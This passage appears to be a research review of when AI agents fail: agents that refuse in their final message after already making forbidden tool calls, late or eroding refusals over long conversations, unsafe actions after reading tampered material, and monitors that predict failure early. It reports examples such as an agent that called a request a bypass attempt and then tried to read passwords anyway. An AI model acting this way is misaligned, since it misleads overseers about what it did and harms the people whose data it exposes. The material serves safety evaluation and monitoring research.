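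Yu and colleagues argue that the refusal doesn't stop the agent because the loop doesn't treat it as final. That seems right but incomplete. If a developer made the program stop at any refusal, the agent would abandon legitimate tasks in which it declines only one step. Yu and colleagues propose a separate layer that compares each tool call with what the agent has already declared. When they replayed the recorded failures, the layer flagged every unsafe call before the agent changed anything. However, this was an easy test because the layer reused the detection code from their scoring program.

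### Acting first and refusing afterwards

A much larger study with newer models also found agents that both refused and acted, but it mostly can't show which came first. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) collected 17,420 runs from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces from six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. They counted the runs in which an agent given a harmful request both made a forbidden tool call and refused in its final message.

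With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words but still made a forbidden tool call in 21% of its runs, compared with 2% to 8% for the other models. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised GPT-5.2's rate to 28%. Under that prompt, 211 of its 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. When the prompt instead told the agent to check that each action was authorised, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

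The refusals in these figures come from the last message, after all the tool calls. An agent might query some records, find that they are private and decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira point this out, but argue that the query is already a violation because the data was marked as sensitive in the tool descriptions. Either way, the results show that a monitor can't rely on the final text to tell whether the agent did something forbidden, but they don't show that agents break their early refusals.

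Claude's low rate is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the ordinary prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were about equally unsafe, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

In one run, Claude objected before it acted. In its reasoning, it identified the request as an attempt to get around its safety training and decided not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, saying it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The experimenters' blocking software stopped the calls.

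### Whether a refusal in chat predicts the action

Developers often test a model's refusals in ordinary chat and then deploy it as an agent. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested how well refusals in chat carry over to agents. They wrote matched chat and agent versions of 384 harmful requests, giving the agent tools, and ran them on five open-weight models. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary agent version.

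These figures should be compared with the rate of unsafe calls on requests that the model did not refuse in chat, which can be calculated from Gupta and colleagues' published rates. Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 51.9% of those. Its overall rate of unsafe calls was 54.4%, so its rate on the remaining 24.7% of requests must have been (0.544 − 0.753 × 0.519) / 0.247, or about 62%.

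| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat predicts safer behaviour in every model, but only weakly for Qwen3-14B. For Llama 3.1 70B, a refusal is associated with roughly half the risk. Command R's low rates are misleading because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

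The agent versions name specific tools and the chat versions don't, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut Gemma's rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's rate was still 39%, down from 63%.

A signal measured during the agent's own run was a better predictor. Gupta and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model's hidden states by comparing harmful and harmless chat requests, then measured it at the position where the model decides how to respond to the agent version. A weaker refusal signal predicted an unsafe call with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of those cases, the model made no tool call rather than a safe one. The direction therefore seems to affect whether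 the model acts more than which action it chooses.

A model can also recognise that an action is unsafe without deciding against it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports experiments that edited the hidden states of three open-weight models. Edits that pushed a model's stated judgement towards "block" changed its preference for the action much less than edits aimed at the action itself. The information about safety was still present when the model chose an action.

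### Starting a harmful task and stopping later

Agents can also do the opposite, accepting a task and then refusing partway through. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured first-step refusals separately from later ones in agents that operate a phone. For the first-step test, they gave the agent a harmful task and a picture of the home screen and recorded only its first action. They also ran 50 tasks from start to finish on a real phone, with a person approving each action and blocking the final harmful one.

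| Model | Refused at the first step | Refused at any point on the phone | Completed the task on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |

If we take these figures at face value, about half of GPT-5.4's refusals came after it had started, so a first-step test would have made it look much less safe than it was. For the two small phone models at the bottom, the first step accurately predicted the rest because they never refused.

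The columns are not fully comparable, because the first-step test used 1,381 tasks and the 50 tasks on the phone may have included more of the kind that GPT-5.4 refuses. In a third test, which showed the agents recorded screenshots of 144 tasks one step at a time, GPT-5.4's refusal rate was 38.2%, almost the same as at the first step. But that test ended as soon as the agent left the recorded route, so it may have missed later refusals.

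Late refusals seem less common when the agent gets detailed instructions at the start. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) separated immediate refusals from those that came after at least one tool call. They tested agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with simulated tools, using the versions with step-by-step instructions. Only a small percentage of refusals were late. The share grew when the researchers added long stretches of filler text, especially for Grok 4 Fast. One explanation they suggest is that early steps, such as a web search, are often harmless in themselves, and the agent objects only when it has to post or send something.

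A late refusal may prevent the worst outcome but not all harm, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show how much harm an agent did. In AgentHarm, an agent that refuses partway still gets a partial harm score for the steps it completed. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) likewise reports refusals separately from the share of harmful steps completed. If a task has four harmful steps and the agent refuses after two, the run counts as a refusal but has a harm score of 0.5. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, has a separate category for agents that attempt the task and then refuse.

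### More turns, more failures

Agents have more opportunities to do something unsafe in longer interactions. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as workplace agents in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. Another model played a user who tried to obtain something the workplace's rules forbade. The table shows how often the agent had carried out a forbidden action when the conversation was limited to one, four or eight turns, and when it could run to its full length.

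| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A one-turn test would find less than a third of the failures in each of these models. But the results don't show that the agents become less careful as the conversation goes on. GPT-4o's failure rate rose by 5 points in the first turn, about 2 points per turn over the next three, and 1.5 points per turn over the four after that, so its average risk per turn fell. This could be because the conversations most prone to failure fail first. If so, the risk might still rise within the remaining conversations.

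Asif and colleagues also plotted the timing of 16 unsafe runs. None failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. These runs failed much later than the table suggests, since half of GPT-4o's failures came within four turns. They illustrate delayed failure but are probably not typical.

The simulated user often tries again after an early refusal, because it responds to what the agent says. When the user could not see the agent's replies, GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 22% to 11%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 4% to 1%. Asif and colleagues report that some agents followed the rules at first and then gave in, which was rare for the strongest models and more common for weaker ones.

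Tool outputs may also draw a model's attention away from a harmful request, as *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) proposes. The paper reports that models working with images refuse harmful requests less often as the number of tool calls increases. In one example, Qwen3-VL refused to explain how to disable a door lock when it had no tools, but explained it after five tool calls. The trend alone is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because requests that need many tool calls may differ from those that need few.

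An agent given a harmless task can still act unsafely after reading material that someone has tampered with. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenART Arena*, which gave agents harmless tasks in simulated workplaces containing such material. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the tasks typically needed about 97 tool calls. Across 10,000 trajectories, the first unsafe action came a median of 37 actions after the agent first read the tampered material, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 20 to 66 actions. Agents typically read the material 23% of the way through the run and acted unsafely 64% of the way through.

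All of these trajectories ended unsafely, so we can't use the delays to estimate how likely an agent is to fail after reading such material. But they show why the first message is a poor place to look for this kind of failure. At that point, the agent had good reason to accept the task and had not yet read the material that would mislead it. A monitor that noticed the problem when the agent read the material would usually have dozens of actions in which to stop the agent.

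### Harm that no single step contains

An agent can cause harm without taking any step that looks unsafe. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be part of its job, but doing one after the other can leak the file. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for such sequences. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

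From 285 training runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often an agent moves from one level to another in a single step. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

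Within five steps, the chance is 46%. The monitor uses separate estimates for four kinds of task and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation in the coming steps passes a threshold.

On 72 held-out runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. Showing it the last three steps raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

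The kind of task may explain nearly all of the monitor's success. Across the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 debugging and system administration tasks. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). That is about as good as the real monitor, and the warning comes earlier. These results therefore don't show that tracking the agent's steps improves the prediction of which runs will go wrong, though it could still help an operator decide when to intervene.

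The labels may also overstate the danger of communication tasks. The rules are based on which tools the agent used, not what it wrote, so sending an email after reading sensitive data can count as a violation even if the agent removed all the private details. Nearly all the runs used Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment, and a small check with Claude Haiku gave similar rates for each kind of task.

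## Research and coding agents: how early failure can be foreseen

Some of the most direct measurements of when an outcome becomes settled come from studies of agents that answer research questions or fix software bugs. These studies measure success at a task rather than safety. The outcome is clear because each question has a known answer or each bug has a set of tests, and experimenters can repeat the same task many times. They can therefore check how well an early signal predicts the outcome and measure how the chance of success changes from step to step.

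### Confidence halfway through a search

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, as research agents. The agents could search the web and open pages, with up to 80 tool calls per question. The questions came from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, from its Chinese counterpart, and from the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times. The agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every tool call, and the team computed four other measures of uncertainty from the token probabilities.

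At the last step, stated confidence separated successful from failed runs with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the five signals exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the run they were all below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help, and the best summary of confidence over time, the lowest score so far, reached only 0.62 halfway. These figures are averages over models and tests. The largest model, Kimi K2.6, did somewhat better, with 0.67 halfway.

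The agents were also badly overconfident. Their average confidence halfway through a run was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Overconfidence by itself doesn't lower the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the runs. The problem was that successful and failed runs had similar scores until late. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

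Part of the weakness may come from what the agents were asked. In the main experiment, they rated how likely the current step was to turn up useful information. In two alternative versions, tested on one model with a similar pattern of results, the model estimated the chance that the current path would lead to the right answer. An agent can abandon that path and still succeed, so an accurate answer to any of these questions could be a poor forecast of the outcome. The agents were not asked to estimate the prefix value, which includes the chance of succeeding by another route.

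### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent gives up one search direction and tries another. In one example, the agent had to name a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70 and then 65. Its confidence fell to 60 when it switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and to a low of 55 when it combined the two clues. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 85 and later to 95.

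The team counted these changes by searching the runs for phrases like "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The share was 69.7% on the Chinese version and 36.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. The true figures are probably higher, because when people marked the switches in 200 runs, the phrase search had found only about three quarters of them and had raised almost no false alarms.

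If switching makes early confidence irrelevant, confidence should become more informative after the last switch. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 by the fifth step after it. This pattern could also arise because harder questions lead to more switches. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for GLM-4.7 alone, on BrowseComp questions grouped by how many of the model's eight attempts at each succeeded.

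| Successful attempts | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 of 8 | 95.0% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3 to 5 of 8 | 86.4% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6 to 8 of 8 | 64.1% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

The rise appears in all three groups, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. It's less clear that switching causes the rise. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway, and an agent may stop switching because it has found a convincing answer. A better test would compare steps equally far from the end, in runs with and without a later switch. The early signals were also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch, although the longer runs the team used to track the signals over time may have had more switches.

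Coding agents gave a stronger early signal. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, stated confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 in three models. Only half of the runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. Li and colleagues suggest that commands which change files make it harder to switch direction, so early confidence is more often about the path the agent ends up taking. This is plausible, but the AUROC hardly rose between 20% and 70% of the run (from 0.76 to 0.78 in Qwen3.5-122B, for example). We would also expect this if confidence mostly reflected how hard the task was.

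### Measuring the chance of success at each step

A more direct way to judge how a run is going is to let the agent continue from the same point many times. Shen and colleagues, whose definition of the prefix value appeared in the first section, did this for failed runs of two coding agents, one using Qwen3.6-27B and the other Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks were bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, which uses software tests to check each fix. Each agent had at most 100 steps per task.

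The team reran each failed run's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and excluded about a quarter of the runs because their outputs didn't match the originals. For the rest, they saved the state of the environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that. From each saved state, the agent received the recorded conversation so far and continued eight separate times, each time with the steps it had left.

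The team plots the share of successful continuations at each point as a prefix-value curve. Where the curve falls by at least 0.25 between neighbouring points, they test points in between to narrow the fall to a single step if possible. They then run up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest fall. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations.

In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded after step 5 and none of 32 after step 6. At step 6, the agent only searched for code, which changed nothing, but it did so because it had wrongly concluded that the bug was in a different part of the library.

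Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest fall in prefix value. The point of no return is the earliest step from which they can be 95% confident, at each later measurement, that the chance of success is below 15%. A point meets this threshold if, for instance, all 24 continuations from it fail. A run past the point of no return could therefore still have a small chance of success.

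They also distinguish sudden losses from gradual erosion. A loss is sudden if one fall makes up at least half of the total decline. Suppose the prefix value goes from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.1 and 0. The middle fall of 0.4 is two thirds of the total, so the loss is sudden. If the value instead fell by 0.1 at each of six steps, the loss would be gradual erosion.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
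| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Sudden loss | 17 | 20 |
| Gradual erosion | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the decisive step | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |
| Decisive step within the first five steps | 4 runs | 9 runs |
| Decisive step only at the last step | 0 runs | 9 runs |
| Median delay until the point of no return | 6 steps | 19 steps |

The largest fall usually came early, but rarely at the very start. In 35 of the larger agent's 47 runs, it came by the first code edit, while the agent was still working out what was wrong.

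An early decisive step doesn't always settle the outcome. In one of the smaller agent's runs, the largest fall came within the first five steps but made up only 14% of the decline, and the point of no return came at step 71. The agent can also recover. In one of the larger agent's runs, only 1 of 24 continuations succeeded after step 5, but 4 of 8 succeeded after step 10. Stopping that run at step 5 would have looked sensible, but it would have given up a reasonable chance of success.

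The estimated positions of the decisive steps are also rough. When the team simulated the procedure on curves with a known decisive step, it found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The step limit is a further problem for the smaller agent, because 58% of its continuations ran out of steps. When the team gave ten of its runs the full 100 steps from every point, the decisive step moved later in all ten, so some of the agent's early losses seem to come from having too few steps left rather than from a wrong idea.

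The choice of tasks also limits how widely these results apply. The team measured only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of 150 tasks for the larger agent and 44 for the smaller one. In 105 of the 150 tasks, the larger agent succeeded every time or failed every time, so the outcome was probably close to settled before the first step. The curves therefore describe when a run goes wrong on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Because all the measured runs failed, the curves can't show how often successful runs go through an equally bad stretch and recover.

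More capable models may also fail later in a task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used an AI judge to identify the first stage that the agent got wrong in each failed coding run. More than half of Nemotron-3 30B's failures were in finding the right file, an early stage. When the much larger Nemotron-3 550B failed, it had usually found the right file and lines but written a faulty fix. However, Shen and colleagues' two agents had almost the same median point of failure.

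### Where AI judges place the mistake

AI judges may not be reliable enough to settle such questions. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-6.1 Sol, to read the larger agent's 47 failed runs and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, compared with 14 of 240 for the smaller agent.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the measured decisive step is uncertain and the earliest mistake need not be the most harmful one. But the team also measured the prefix value just before and just after the steps that the judges had marked. The value did not fall at 64 of these 95 steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, the test could easily miss a small fall, but it should have caught most of the large ones.

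In the Matplotlib run, three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth marked step 49, long after the agent had lost almost any chance of success. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so their reports would have been a poor basis for deciding which runs to stop.

### Predicting failure from the first steps

Several studies have found useful signals much earlier. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from an agent's first tool call. The agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia-like pages, and in some runs the experimenters returned the wrong pages throughout. A logistic regression used only simple features of the first step, such as how many words the question shared with the returned text and how often the agent hedged. It predicted failure with an AUROC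 of 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding the runs with shuffled text, the most obvious kind of corruption, lowered these figures to 0.751 and 0.763.

The experiment made early prediction easier than usual, because a bad first result meant later ones would be bad too. A predictor could do well just by detecting the type of run. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average answer score was 44.8 out of 100 with correct pages, 9.5 with plausible wrong pages and 4.7 with shuffled text.

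In another condition, the agent got a misleading result early but could find correct pages later. The answer score recovered to 39.1, and the predictor's AUROC fell to 0.516. The test's design partly explains the fall in AUROC, because every run in this condition starts with misleading evidence and the predictor can no longer use its most useful contrast. The recovery in the score is better evidence that a bad first step doesn't have to determine the outcome.

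In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found a signal of failure in the first tenth of coding agents' runs that had not been deliberately corrupted. They reduced each message to a type of activity, such as searching or editing, and recorded which activities tend to follow which. They predicted failure from features such as how often the agent performed each activity and how often it met an error. The table gives the AUROC on two collections of coding runs, one of which, SWE-smith, is synthetic.

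| Share of the run read | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| 25% | 0.656 | 0.687 |
| 50% | 0.726 | 0.681 |
| 75% | 0.726 | 0.688 |
| 100% | 0.773 | 0.682 |

On SWE-agent, the prediction improves as the run goes on, but the first tenth of the run already provides more than half of the improvement over guessing. On SWE-smith, reading the rest of the run makes the prediction slightly worse, though this could easily be noise because the test set contains only about 100 runs. A signal that is present at the start and never grows may reflect the task more than the agent's attempt at it.

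Both this study and the one by Li and colleagues measure time as a share of the finished run. The length of a run isn't known until it ends, so a live monitor would have to use a fixed number of steps or tokens, and its results could be worse.

High scores can also mislead when most runs fail. Cho and colleagues describe a simple monitor that flagged failing SWE-agent runs after reading 32% of the run on average, with an F1 score of 0.904. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have given an F1 score of 0.914.

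An agent's behaviour may be a better early signal of failure than its stated confidence. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. GLM-5.1's warnings had an AUROC of 0.622 after a tenth of the run and 0.680 halfway, compared with 0.555 and 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. By the end of the run, confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the warnings.

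Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, also found that behaviour was more informative than stated confidence. They studied 2,183 runs of web-browsing agents based on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their predictor used signs such as repeated actions and error messages, along with how consistently the model answered when asked several times what to do next. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for stated confidence.

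Pan and colleagues, however, trained their predictor to tell whether a run had passed the first serious error that the agent never corrected, rather than to predict the final outcome. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash mark where this error occurred. They argue that labeling every prefix of a failed run as failing is wrong, because such a run may start with the same correct steps as a successful one.

This labelling makes sense for detecting an error that has already happened, but a forecast doesn't need it. If an opening leads to failure 40% of the time, a predictor trained on final outcomes should learn to output 40%. Pan and colleagues' AUROCs also combine short and long prefixes. The long ones are more likely to end after the error, so the AUROCs don't show how well the method works near the start.

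### Whether to stop or restart

A correct warning is useful only if the operator can do something better than let the agent continue. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a monitor for coding agents from a small language model that reads the bug report and the last eight steps. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps because predictions there were too noisy. The team set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. This saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens, depending on the agent's model. With Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor saved 20.4%, and a rule that only counted steps saved 11.4%. Counting steps was therefore enough to get more than half of the saving, because failed runs tend to be longer.

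Wang and colleagues also tried restarting the stopped runs, using a looser threshold that stopped about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could see the stopped run's edits and choose whether to use them, the share rose to 71.8%, so runs that were likely to fail often contained useful work.

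Those restarted runs had a fresh budget, and restarting looks worse when both attempts share one. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 147,002 coding runs to work out what would have happened under different stopping rules. If an agent has 75,000 tokens in total and stops after 20,000, its second attempt has only 55,000 left and must explore the code again. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold they tried.

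Restarting can still help if the operator knows when to do it. Shen and colleagues restarted the larger agent at points where, judging by their curves, a new attempt was more likely to succeed than the current one. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But finding those points took hundreds of continuations per run, too many for ordinary use. They estimated that restarting at the step marked by an AI judge would have slightly lowered the success rate.

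For research agents, it may be better to wait until the agent finishes before acting on low confidence. Li and colleagues compared two published methods on two models. One makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence falls below 80. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90, starts it again with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, the second method was more accurate on all three tests.

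The best way to handle a failing run also depends on why it is failing. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that predictors for coding agents should target the cause of a failure as well as whether it will happen. A new attempt can succeed if the first run went wrong by chance, but it is mostly wasted on a bug the model can't fix.

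## Whether an early signal describes the response or only the prompt

Some bugs are much harder to fix than others, so a predictor can rank failed runs above successful ones without learning anything from the runs themselves. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the size of this effect using collections in which the same agent had attempted each task several times. First-token refusal probes may likewise predict how a model usually responds to a prompt, but not how a particular response will turn out.

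### Counting the pairs

In their example, an agent tried to fix two bugs in the web framework Django, ten times each. It fixed the easier bug nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and scores it by its bug's failure rate, 0.1 for the easier bug and 0.9 for the harder one. The AUROC compares every failed run with every successful run, and with ten of each there are 100 pairs.

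| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Predictor's ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder bug | Easier bug | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct | 81 |
| Easier bug | Easier bug | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Harder bug | Harder bug | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Easier bug | Harder bug | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The credit adds up to 90 out of 100, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within each task, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50.

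The AUROC over all runs together is the pooled AUROC. The within-task AUROC uses only pairs from the same task and the same model. If w is the share of all pairs that are of this kind, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC of the remaining pairs

In the example, w is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as tasks are added, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks. With 250 copies of each Django bug, only 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs (0.07%) would come from the same task, and the pooled AUROC would still be 0.90.

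In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs are from different tasks or different models. Ranking every pair from the same task and model correctly, instead of guessing, would therefore raise a monitor's pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

### What the early part of an agent's run adds

On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. This is a ceiling for predicting from task difficulty alone, because the predictor used the results of other attempts at the same task. A predictor given only the bug report and the name of the software project reached 0.598. Given this gap, published monitors could be using more than difficulty, but a high pooled score can't show that they are.

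The table compares the ceiling with a predictor that read the first few turns of each run.

| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None, failure rate known | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Later rows include fewer runs because the short ones have ended, but this doesn't explain the improvement. In a fixed set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC also rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

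Other early monitors had within-task AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.55. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Cho and colleagues' method, and their version scored 0.507 after one turn. Probes on the hidden states of two newer models averaged 0.509 and 0.513, although the software project could be identified almost perfectly from the same hidden states. For one of those models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal such as 0.53.

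The signal was also stronger for weaker agents. Across 17 models in another collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, but the models differ in too many respects to be sure.

To find out how accurate a monitor must be to help, the team replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and simulated monitors of different accuracy. Each monitor could stop a run after five turns, which freed tokens for other tasks. Adding the monitor to a policy that already chose promising tasks helped only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. In a second collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

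Choosing the right tasks made a much larger difference. With 2 million tokens, one such policy solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. The policy was given each task's average token use beforehand, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

These thresholds apply when the goal is to save tokens. An operator who wants to prevent a dangerous action might reasonably stop a run on a weaker signal, because a false alarm would do little harm compared with the action.

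### Applying the test to refusal probes

Neither Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues nor Ri and colleagues apply this test to first-token refusal probes, but much of the answer follows from how the probes work.

Ri and colleagues sampled one response per prompt for their probes. Every pair of a refusal and a compliant response therefore comes from two different prompts, and w is zero. Even with an AUROC of 0.97, we can't tell whether the probe could separate a refusal from a compliant response to the same prompt.

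In most of the models tested, the probe at the first thinking token probably couldn't distinguish between responses to the same prompt. Those responses can have different hidden states at that token only if the token itself differs. For Olmo, the classifier based on the token's text had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 with no measurable uncertainty, as it would if every trace began with the same token. All responses to a prompt would then get the same probe score, apart from numerical noise. GPT-OSS is a possible exception, because its first tokens carried a little information (AUROC 0.601).

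The first token may be more useful in chat models that answer directly. *SDialog* reports that Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, so most responses to such a request begin the same way. But this average may include borderline requests, where the model sometimes opens with "I" and refuses, and other times starts differently and complies.

A probe that only estimates each prompt's refusal rate can still have an excellent pooled AUROC. Suppose a model always refuses 450 of 1,000 prompts, always answers another 450 and refuses the remaining 100 half the time. With one response per prompt, we'd expect 500 refusals and 500 compliant responses. Given that split, a probe that scored each prompt by its true refusal rate would tie on 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs of a refusal and a compliant response and rank the rest correctly, for an AUROC of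 0.995. But its scores couldn't predict which of the 100 borderline prompts the model would refuse.

The same example shows why low continuation variance has to be compared with its value before the model starts writing. 4q(1 − q) is 0 for the 900 settled prompts and 1 for the 100 borderline ones, so its average starts at 0.1. Ri and colleagues found values below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and compared them with the 0.875 expected from coin flips. The first fifth of the trace may have settled very little if the starting value was also below 0.2, but it settled most of what had been open if the starting value was 0.6. The 32 complete responses per prompt that the team sampled for another test would be enough to estimate the starting value.

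### How much refusal varies between samples

The number of borderline prompts depends on the model, the sampling temperature and the prompt set. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Over 20 responses per prompt, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed among five responses at the same temperature.

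| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

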